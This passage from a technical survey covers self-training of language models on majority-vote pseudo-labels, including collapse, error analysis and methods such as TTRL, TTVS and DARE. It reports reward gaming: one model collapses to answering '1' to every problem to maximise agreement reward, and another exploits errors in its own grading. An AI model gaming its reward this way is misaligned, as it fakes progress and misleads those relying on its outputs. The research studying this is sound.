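Wang and colleagues, who developed PC-Dr.DPO, separate two causes of a wrong pseudo-label. The first, which they call population-majority bias, is that the model's most probable answer is wrong. The second, finite-rollout variation, is that the samples happen to favour a different answer.

They work this out for problems with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the chance that a vote of $m$ samples picks the less probable answer. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is then

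$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

If the correct answer leads, $U$ equals $V$. If the wrong answer leads, $U$ equals $1-V$, because the vote is right only when the draw is lucky. With $\rho$ as the probability that a single solution is right, their limit on chance variation is the earlier guarantee for votes, applied to two answers:

$$V \le \exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

The table applies this to a problem the model solves 60% of the time and one it solves 40% of the time.

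| Samples in the vote | Wrong label if $\rho$ = 60% | Wrong label if $\rho$ = 40% | Upper limit on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 84% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% | 61% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | 13% |

With enough samples, the majority vote almost always returns the model's most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. The share of wrong labels in a training set therefore approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is wrong. If that share is 30%, a larger vote cannot bring the label error much below 30%, and neither can collecting more problems of the same kind.

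A wrong answer can also win 90% of the votes, so you can't tell from the samples which problems have a wrong majority answer. PC-Dr.DPO therefore targets only chance variation.

Their experiments show both kinds of error. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which was right 46.8% of the time before training, trained on 83 problems from the AMC, a high-school mathematics competition. Increasing the vote from 16 to 64 samples made its pseudo-labels steadier and its gains more stable. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right only 0.8% of the time on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. During training, its pseudo-labels remained almost entirely wrong while the average vote share approached 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which started at 0.3%, also collapsed there. PC-Dr.DPO prevented neither collapse, as we would expect if wrong majorities rather than chance caused them.

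### One answer for every problem

A model can also raise its agreement with itself by ignoring the problems. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each training step, the model generated 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and was rewarded for those that matched the majority answer. The researchers compared this self-training with training on gold labels, using three sets of training problems, and measured sampled accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC.

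On 12,000 MATH problems and 919 older AIME problems, training on majority votes reached about the same peak accuracy as training on gold labels. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, the two methods improved at a similar rate at first. Accuracy with votes then peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and collapsed, while accuracy with gold labels kept rising. At its peak, accuracy with votes was about double the original model's and about three quarters of what training on gold labels eventually reached. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came before the model had seen every DAPO problem once.

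After 1,200 steps, the model produced incoherent text and answered 1 to every problem. Agreement among the samples jumped when accuracy fell, and the model's output moved sharply away from the original model's.

The reward explains why a constant answer is optimal. With many samples, a solution's expected reward is the probability of the leading answer, so the average over $n$ problems is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a P(a \mid x_i)$$

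The highest possible reward is 1. A model that solves every problem correctly gets it, but so does a model that always answers "1", because the reward formula does not use the correct answers. Always answering "1" is also much easier to learn than competition mathematics. The experiment included a penalty for moving away from the original model, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

Collapsing to a constant answer gains the model more reward on harder problems, because its real attempts to solve them agree less often. On the easiest third of the DAPO problems, agreement quickly rose to about 90%, so a constant answer could add little reward, and accuracy did not collapse over three passes through the data. With the MATH problems, accuracy also collapsed, but only after more than two passes. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different pre-training, likewise remained stable on MATH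 and collapsed on DAPO.

For the model to collapse to a constant answer, the labels must also change along with it. If the labels come from the original model's votes and stay fixed, a constant answer matches only the few problems with that label, and training was much more stable with such labels. ScPO computes its votes once per round, so a constant answer would not help within a round. This may be one reason its vote accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing, although Prasad and colleagues also ran far fewer updates.

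The same study trained the model directly on the unlabelled test problems. A 32-sample vote by the trained model was only modestly more accurate than one by the original model, with larger gains on larger tests. Accuracy did not collapse, even though the samples ended up agreeing on nearly every problem. The researchers suggest that with a small test, such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settles on an answer to each problem and then receives no further training signal. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree, so training continues to push the model towards a simple rule.

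### How correct answers disappear

An average score can hide what happens to individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately while three models trained on test problems without answers. At every step, the model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the majority answer became the label.

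For each problem, the researchers compared the share of correct solutions at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five. They counted a problem as learned if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%, and as degraded if it started at 50% or more and fell by more than 20 percentage points, unless the problem still met their standard for being reliably solved. Across the three models and two of the tests, 44.5% of problems were reliably solved throughout, 21.6% were degraded and 0.7% were learned.

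| | Degraded | Learned | Sampled accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 12.0% | 1.2% | 20.6% → 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 1.2% | 0.0% | 43.6% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that training mostly sharpens answers to problems the model could already solve, and that the model gets worse on about 31 times as many problems as it learns to solve. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance because their definitions of degradation and learning are not symmetrical. A fall from 55% to 30% counts as degradation, but a rise from 20% to 100% is classed as "marginal stable" rather than as learning.

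The figures for MATH-500 are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores. Among Llama's degraded problems, the share of correct solutions fell by 63 points on average. Multiplying the size of each category by its average change implies that Llama's overall accuracy fell by about 36 points, but Lin and colleagues report a rise of 8.2. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives a fall of 9 points, compared with a reported rise of 3.8. The calculation already includes gains in other categories, so those gains cannot explain the difference, although Lin and colleagues argue that they mask the damage. Part of the difference may arise because they measured the categories on samples drawn during training and the accuracy in separate tests. Until someone resolves the conflict, the percentages of degraded problems are not reliable estimates of the harm.

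To see when the losses happen, Lin and colleagues tracked how often the correct answer won the vote on problems that ended up degraded or had never been reliably solved. For Llama on MATH-500, it won about 58% of the time at the start and almost never in the last third of training. They use the term "extinction window" for the period in which the correct answer can still win. This window lasted for roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME problems.

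The figures show that the correct answer was often competitive early on, but that it rarely recovered once a wrong answer took over. They do not show that correct answers usually lose, because the analysis covers only problems that ended badly, which made some decline inevitable.

The flip rate is the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one training step to the next. It can be measured without gold labels, and it shows when the chance to correct a wrong majority is ending. It rose early in training, while right and wrong answers were still competing, and fell as the votes settled. For Llama on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped, presumably on the problems where the final majority was wrong. A low flip rate alone cannot identify a wrong answer, since the votes also settle when the model is right.

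Lin and colleagues found the most damage where a model's ability roughly matched the difficulty of the problems, with initial accuracy between about 30% and 70%. If a model almost never solves a problem, it has little accuracy to lose, and if it nearly always solves it, a wrong answer is unlikely to become the majority answer.

### How early the winner is decided

On a close problem, chance can decide which answer wins, because the first few votes may go either way and training then reinforces the result. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely each outcome is.

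Their simplest case has two leading answers, each with its own adjustable score. Let $\zeta_0$ be the gap between the two scores before training, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the training steps are small, the chance that the runner-up eventually wins is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

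Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\eta$ is the effective size of a training step, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. The runner-up wins half the time when the vote starts tied, and less often as the initial gap grows.

In one simulated question with ten options, two close leaders and eight samples per step, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. According to the formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%, because the noise would be smaller relative to the gap. In 90% of the simulated runs, the last change of leader came long before the typical run had settled on an answer, so the outcome is largely fixed while the vote still looks divided.

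In a real model, the answers share parameters, so changing one answer's score also changes the others. Suppose training lowers the scores of several unpopular answers, and one of the two leading answers is more closely tied to them than the other is. That leader's score will fall along with theirs, and it may lose even though it started ahead. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. When they ignored it, they had to multiply the step size in the formula by 12 to 40 to fit the results.

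The researchers tested their predictions on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They trained three models, with one to seven billion parameters, on 500 questions each. In the main experiments, every run used a single question and stopped when one letter reached a probability of 95%. The models answered with only a letter and no reasoning, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every answer. Before training, they measured how strongly the scores were linked and simulated the rest.

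The predictions were judged by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The simulations scored between 0.12 and 0.16 in the five main comparisons. A statistical model that used the initial probabilities scored between 0.18 and 0.23, even though it had the advantage of being fitted to the actual outcomes. The predicted percentages were sometimes too extreme or too cautious, but the simulations were good at separating likely upsets from unlikely ones.

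Hwang and colleagues also continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps. On all 1,792 questions where an answer reached 95%, that answer remained the winner for the rest of the experiment, even if it was wrong.

Chance early in training can also help a correct answer overtake a wrong majority. In 113 of the 500 questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right, so the model would have been corrected if the runner-up had won. Training on many questions together made the original leader less likely to win, at 68% in sets of 64 compared with 83% without shared training. But joint training also shifted the model towards particular letters, much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted towards a single number, so a change of leader was not necessarily an improvement.

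The results may not fully carry over to problems that require long solutions, where many different texts can lead to the same answer and training may teach a method instead of just raising the score of a letter. Locked answers on training problems are also consistent with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong majorities often became correct on held-out problems. What the model learns from other problems helps it on a held-out problem, and training never reinforces its wrong answer to that problem.

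### Right answers with faulty reasoning

The majority answer can be correct even when many of the solutions that reach it use faulty reasoning, and checking answers against gold labels does not catch that reasoning either.

*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* examines this with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote several solutions to each question, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the reasoning was correct. Even among the solutions whose answers had the highest vote shares, the reasoning was correct much less often than the answer. A stricter vote threshold would therefore still let through solutions with incorrect reasoning.

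Gold labels can even make the reasoning worse. The researchers trained the same model on ARC-Challenge and rewarded every solution that reached the correct option.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge | Correct answers | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| After training on gold labels | 87.4% | 73.6% |

Answer accuracy rose by 2.9 points, but reasoning accuracy, as judged by another language model, fell by 5.6. After training, the model tended to discuss every option at length and made mistakes about some of them. In one example, it correctly chose 0°C as the freezing point of water but also gave 32°F as the boiling point. Part of the decline may be due to longer solutions, which contain more statements that could be wrong. Still, the reward depended only on the answer, so it did not penalize such errors.

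The gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is probably largest on multiple-choice tests, where a model can guess correctly or eliminate options for bad reasons. On GSM8K, the untrained model's answers and reasoning were both correct 84.2% of the time. It is hard to get the right number from a multi-step calculation without doing most of the steps correctly.

### Does training add new abilities?

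Self-training may mainly make a model's existing answers more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the reinforcement learning methods of the time did no more than that, even with reliable labels. They compared trained models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family and with up to 32 billion parameters, with their base models. The rewards came from gold labels for mathematics and automatic tests for programming.

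One study compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, because a problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts is still within its reach. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all the tests when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

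On one set of training problems, sampled accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over the course of training, while pass@256 steadily fell. *Mind the Gap* found a similar decline when models graded their own solutions, but not when solutions were selected using gold labels.

Reinforcement learning can lose rare solutions even when every label is correct. If a model rarely solves a problem, its samples usually contain no correct solution, so the correct method gets no reward. Training on other problems may then make that method rarer still. Yue and colleagues found that training increased the number of problems the model never solved. Sampling 32 solutions per problem during training, instead of eight, raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one as k grew.

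Small samples suggest that luck does not explain most of a base model's success when it has hundreds of attempts to reach the right number. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. Results were similar in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

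Too little randomness in sampling does not fully explain why the trained model falls behind the base model. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model remained ahead.

They also used the average probability that the base model gave to each token to measure how likely it was to write the trained model's solutions. These solutions were among the ones it was most likely to write. This supports the view that training had concentrated the model's output on methods it already had, although the check covered only two AIME problems. A model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, so comparing models in this way can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

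Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but nobody would have seen it produce the full solution. Making existing abilities more reliable can therefore make new results possible in practice, especially on long problems. The base models could solve most of the problems in Yue and colleagues' tests within a few hundred attempts, so those tests contain few problems of this kind.

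Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might take reinforcement learning beyond the base model's abilities, but left open whether more training would eventually do so. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can exceed those abilities if it follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. Early practice could raise the success rate on a hard problem, as in the easy-to-hard training that Liu and colleagues studied. If the rate rose from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 20, eight attempts would have a 34% chance of including a correct solution.

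Evidence is mixed on whether training on majority votes helps a model solve problems that the vote initially got wrong. Lin and colleagues found that almost no problems went from rarely solved to usually solved. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues found that after training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the problems its initial vote had solved, plus some the vote had missed. The initial vote is therefore not a strict ceiling. But the untrained model may have occasionally solved those extra problems, so they do not show that it learned to solve problems it never could before.

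As of late 2026, researchers mainly disagree about which kinds of training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The experiments by Yue and colleagues are good evidence that relatively short training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. They do not show that the same limit applies to longer or more varied training, or to the much stronger models built since.

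## What lets improvement continue

Later rounds add less for several reasons, and the methods developed since 2025 each address a different one. Some update the labels as the model improves, some add new problems, some use outside checks, and some reward more than just the most common answer. Most of the experiments report only single-answer accuracy, so it is often unclear whether majority-vote accuracy also improved.

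### Taking a new vote at every step

ScPO takes its votes once per round, so its pseudo-labels grow out of date as the model trains. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) takes new votes at every training step, so a problem gets a new label each time it comes up. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test problems without using the answers. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for those that match the label and 0 for the rest.

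| Sampled accuracy, before → after TTRL | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 81.6% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 90.9% |

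After training, single samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate on every test than a majority vote over 64 samples from the original model. On MATH-500, its progress closely followed that of a copy trained on the gold labels for the same problems.

Zuo and colleagues found that, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the AMC problems, the accuracy of sampled answers and of a 16-sample majority vote rose together throughout training. Voting also further improved the accuracy of the trained 7-billion-parameter model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports a smaller effect from the same kind of training, with only a modest rise in vote accuracy.

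Single answers can become much more accurate than the original majority vote only if the most common answer changes on some problems, for example because training on one problem helps the model solve another. When a correct answer becomes the most common, a new vote makes it the training label. If the labels were fixed, training would keep rewarding the old wrong answer.

Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish a solution. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and many may have hit the 3,072-token limit. Training on those problems cut the average to 624. A solution without an answer adds nothing useful to a majority vote, so finishing more solutions would raise both single-answer and vote accuracy. But DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B had already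 learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, and it still gained 17.5 points on AIME 2024, or about five of the 30 problems.

TTRL also improved accuracy on AIME 2024 when many of the labels were wrong. At the start of training, majority voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right label for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that gold labels would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up 16.6% of the samples. A wrong label therefore rewarded few solutions, and most of the others correctly received 0 because they were also wrong.

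The 92% reward accuracy overstates how informative the rewards were. Since the model's accuracy was 12.9%, giving every solution a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, but the model would have learned nothing. When a problem's label is wrong, every solution that earns a reward of 1 is also wrong.

### Many small rounds or a few large ones

Taking a new vote at every step makes rounds as short as possible. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, had earlier compared round sizes for training on preference pairs. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on general requests, using an outside reward model to pick the best and worst responses. They kept the total number of pairs fixed, so more rounds meant fewer pairs in each.

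Training in more, smaller rounds gave higher scores and was more stable. Below a certain size, shrinking the rounds further helped only slightly, and Shen and colleagues settled on 20,000 pairs per round. They suggest that small rounds help because the sampled responses and the reference model stay up to date. One drawback of small rounds was that repeated training made the responses longer, and excessive length can lower their quality. The requests were open-ended and GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, so there was no majority-vote accuracy to measure.

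At 256 pairs per update, a round of 20,000 pairs takes about 78 updates. This is close to the 100-step interval that Lanchantin and colleagues later tested on mathematics, where refreshing the sampling model every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step. ScPO's second round on GSM8K was much longer, with about 4,000 updates (6,500 pairs used ten times in batches of 16) on solutions from a single version of the model. Updates with 16 and 256 pairs aren't equivalent, but ScPO would probably have benefited from refreshing its samples sooner.

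### How long training without labels can last

Frequent updates do not remove the risk of collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO competition problems and compared voting with four rewards based on the model's certainty. All five improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. Early on, training on votes matched or beat training on gold labels. They then combined the settings that had made training most stable, but accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

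The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined most slowly with voting and with a reward for confident token choices. Rewarding a solution's total probability favoured shorter and shorter solutions, because each extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since repeated phrases are easy to predict.

He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. Repetition can't explain the failures, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. They suggest that a small set changes the model's answers to particular problems, while a large one changes its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice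 as far from the original, measured by KL divergence, as the model trained on 32.

This may be why TTRL works well on small tests. It also limits what we can learn from TTRL about training on large collections of problems, which developers would need for general improvement. Most of the experiments by He and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the boundary between 128 and 512 problems could be elsewhere for a larger model. The largest model Zuo and colleagues used had 32 billion parameters, and they trained it only on small test sets.

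In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which the original model's majority vote was wrong and more than 40% of its samples agreed on the same wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the labels used in training was correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and the AMC still rose. Some of the benefit of training on votes therefore does not depend on correct labels. The model may be learning to give well-formed answers, or to give its most common answer more often on other problems where that answer is right.

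The collapse can be used to test how much a model is likely to gain from training on gold labels. He et al. trained seven models with majority votes as rewards, using settings chosen to speed up failure, and recorded how long it took for fewer than 1% of the rewards to be accurate. This took between 14 and 195 steps, and models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on gold labels. The test needed no labels and less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would have required.

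### Rewriting the test problems

New problems can restore the disagreement that training depends on. When Prasad and colleagues added test questions in ScPO's third round, majority voting on MATH recovered slightly. In *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model rewrites each test question in several ways that should leave the answer unchanged.

The cyclist problem might become a question about a 60-mile road with one café 20 miles from the start and another 15 miles from the end. The model may do the second subtraction with this wording even if it skips it with the original. TTVS trains on these variants in two ways. One holds a separate vote for each variant. The other pools the solutions to all the variants into a single vote, so the winning answer has to be common across wordings. The model rewrites a question only if between 12.5% and 87.5% of its solutions agree with the majority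 answer.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B reached 85.0% with TTRL and 90.3% with TTVS. Using only separate votes gave 88.4%, and using only pooled votes gave 86.4%. The improvement from TTRL to TTVS was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, from 63.7% to 64.9%. Without the 12.5% minimum, which leaves out questions where the model's answers are very scattered, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 86.4%, so most of the benefit depended on leaving those questions out.

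The variants add no outside information. The rewriting prompt includes the majority answer, so if that answer is wrong, the model may write a new question to fit it. The main results report only single-answer accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether TTVS corrects wrong majorities or makes the model give its existing majority answers more consistently.

### Choosing problems that resemble the target

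New problems can also come from a large collection with reliable checks. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, assembled about 265,000 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. For each test, a program used the model's internal representations to select 1,000 problems that were relevant to the test questions and different from each other. The researchers trained the model on this selection, which they call a test-time curriculum, using GRPO with rewards based on known answers, a separate checking model or automatic program tests. Neither the selection nor the training used the answers to the test questions.

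They compared the curriculum with 1,000 randomly chosen problems and with TTRL. The table shows sampled accuracy at the best point in each run.

| | Start | Random problems | Curriculum | TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 38.3% | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 69.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 49.1% | 56.5% | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, AIME 2025 | 40.8% | 47.5% | 45.8% | 55.8% |
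| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, MATH-500 | 72.0% | 86.3% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, GPQA | 61.9% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.4% |

With Qwen3-8B, random problems provided most of the improvement, and choosing relevant ones added two to three points on these tests. The advantage was larger in programming, where accuracy on Codeforces problems rose from 20.9% to 27.8% with random problems and to 33.4% with the curriculum.

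Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the strongest model at the start, gained more on AIME 2025 from training on its own majority votes than from the curriculum. Hübotter and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had too little left to learn from their fixed collection. Their best results in mathematics with Qwen3-8B came from running TTRL after the curriculum. The curriculum first improves the model with reliable rewards, so its votes on the test problems are better when TTRL begins.

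The curriculum raised both vote accuracy and single-answer accuracy. Averaged over the mathematics tests and GPQA, single answers from the trained Qwen3-8B were more accurate than a 64-sample vote by the original model. Pass@64 rose from 56.7% to 78.5% on AIME 2025 and from 39.7% to 51.4% on CodeElo, another programming test, but fell slightly on GPQA. Yue and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning usually leaves pass@k lower than the base model's when k is large, so these gains are one of the clearer signs that their finding depends on the problems and the training method.

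A change to GRPO probably helped improvement continue. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, normally to about 20% in either direction. Hübotter and colleagues allowed increases of up to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens become more probable faster. With the usual limit, Qwen3-8B's solutions to programming problems steadily lost variety and its test accuracy was poor.

They also estimated how much of the improvement could be due to formatting. If a share $f_0$ of the original model's solutions contained a readable answer, the improvement in reasoning is at least

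$$\text{accuracy after} - \frac{\text{accuracy before}}{f_0}$$

provided that solutions with a readable answer are at least as likely to contain correct reasoning as the others. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this reduces the gain from 15.6 points to 6.0. On AIME 2025, at least 15.3 of the 18.3 points remain. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on AIME 2025, the minimum is −18.6 points, so the calculation cannot show that its reasoning improved. This does not mean that it got worse. The formula treats unfinished solutions as if they would have been right as often as finished ones, but unfinished solutions to hard problems were probably wrong more often.

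Specialising the model has a cost, because the trained models did much worse on unrelated tests than models trained for those tests. The difficulty of the selected problems matters too. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the average size of the learning signal in GRPO, ignoring its sign, is

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is 1 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.6 at 90% and 0.28 at 98%. Choosing problems that the model was likely to solve 20% to 60% of the time helped the small Qwen3-0.6B, because many of the relevant problems were otherwise too hard for it. A weak model needs some successes to learn from, as in the easy-to-hard training that Liu and colleagues studied.

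### Checking solutions with tools

A popular wrong answer can survive any number of votes, but an outside check may expose it. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add such a check to TTRL. A language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and the solution passes if the program's output matches its final answer. A solution that passes counts as $\omega$ votes and any other counts as one:

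$$\text{votes}(a) = \sum_i \bigl(1 + (\omega - 1)\,v_i\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer of solution $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the solution passes and 0 otherwise. In the version of the cyclist example where 40 beats 25 by four votes to three, suppose only the three correct solutions pass and $\omega$ is 3. Then 25 wins by nine votes to four.

The check may not catch this mistake. The solutions that end in 40 leave out a step, but their arithmetic is correct. A program that follows their reasoning would subtract 20 from 60, get 40 and confirm the wrong answer. The check is more useful against calculation errors, though it could catch this mistake if the model included the missing step when writing the program.

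For Qwen3-4B, tool-checked votes raised accuracy over TTRL from 36.4% to 40.0% on AIME 2024, from 71.7% to 74.2% on the AMC and from 88.4% to 89.5% on MATH-500. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the improvement over TTRL was 0.2 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 2 points on the hardest. A larger gain on harder problems is expected, since Liao and colleagues found wrong majorities much more often on hard tests. The main results do not include majority-vote accuracy after training.

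Some tasks have a check that takes less computation and is more reliable. A compiler can test a program and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, and neither becomes less accurate as the model's solutions grow more sophisticated. He et al. argue that rewards based on such checks are more likely to keep working at scale than rewards based on votes or certainty. They tested the idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must search for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number but can check it with a single calculation.

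In that experiment, the model graded its own answers. The share of accurate rewards fell at about step 200, when Qwen3-1.7B-Base started to exploit mistakes in its own grading, but it then recovered and stayed above 50%, and true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-trained version of the model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of the two grading prompts, so even a check that is easy in principle depended on how well the model carried it out. The experiment measured ordinary accuracy on new puzzles and did not compare majority votes.

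### Rewarding more than the top answer

Majority voting treats a losing answer the same whether it has 35% of the samples or 1%. If the correct answer loses narrowly, training on the result makes the model less likely to produce it. Several methods are designed to preserve such answers without outside information.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCOPE, which starts by giving more weight to confident solutions. It scores each reasoning step by how strongly the model favours a few possible next tokens, then weights each solution's vote by its average score. An answer with two confident solutions can therefore beat one with three less confident ones.

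SCOPE then divides the solutions into subgroups and labels each one by a weighted vote over its own random resample of all the solutions. If one answer is far ahead, every subgroup gets the same label. If two answers are close, the subgroups get different labels, so the runner-up is still rewarded in some of them.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) describes DARE, a method that uses no labels. DARE bases the reward for a solution on its answer's share of the samples, and raises it if the model had little uncertainty when writing the solutions that gave that answer. Rare answers get a further bonus if the model seemed sure of them, but DARE discards the rarest ones as noise.

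Suppose three answers have 40%, 35% and 25% of the samples, leaving aside uncertainty and the bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation. The table shows the results, where a positive number makes an answer more likely.

| Share of samples | Signal from a majority vote | Signal from vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1.22 | +0.93 |
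| 35% | −0.82 | +0.08 |
| 25% | −0.82 | −1.61 |

When answers are rewarded by their vote share, training no longer pushes the runner-up down, but the leading answer still gains the most. The leader therefore takes over later, which leaves more time for training on other problems to change the outcome. Vote shares alone cannot put the runner-up ahead. DARE's adjustment for uncertainty and its bonus for rare answers can, but both help only if the model is more certain when it is right.

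The experiments with tool checks, SCOPE and DARE all used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so we can compare them roughly.

| Sampled accuracy after training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, as reported in the three papers | 15.8–16.5% | 47.3–48.9% | 72.6–73.0% |
| Tool-checked votes | 20.8% | 50.9% | 74.6% |
| SCOPE | 22.5% | 51.2% | 76.9% |
| DARE | 19.8% | 50.2% | 73.6% |

The methods improve on TTRL by similar amounts, although only one of them uses a tool. On AIME 2024, each method gains between one and two problems out of 30. On this model, running code to check solutions was no better than making fuller use of the model's own samples.

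Du and colleagues credit most of DARE's improvement over the untrained model to the reward based on vote shares. Compared with TTRL, however, this reward alone added 0.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.7 on the AMC. The rest of DARE's advantage over TTRL came from adding the bonus and removing rare answers. SCOPE did not always improve on TTRL. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 61.7%, compared with 62.9% for TTRL.

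The main results for SCOPE and DARE also cover only single answers. This limitation matters more for them than for most methods, because a reward that protects runner-up answers should improve the vote by letting more correct answers overtake wrong ones that were leading.

### Training for the vote itself

If developers plan to use majority voting, they can make its accuracy the goal of training. This requires gold labels, since the reward depends on whether the winning answer is correct. Suppose a vote over $N$ samples succeeds when at least $k$ of them are right, and each is right with probability $p$. The benefit of a small increase in $p$ is then

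$$\frac{d}{dp}P(\text{vote is right}) = N\binom{N-1}{k-1}p^{\,k-1}(1-p)^{N-k}$$

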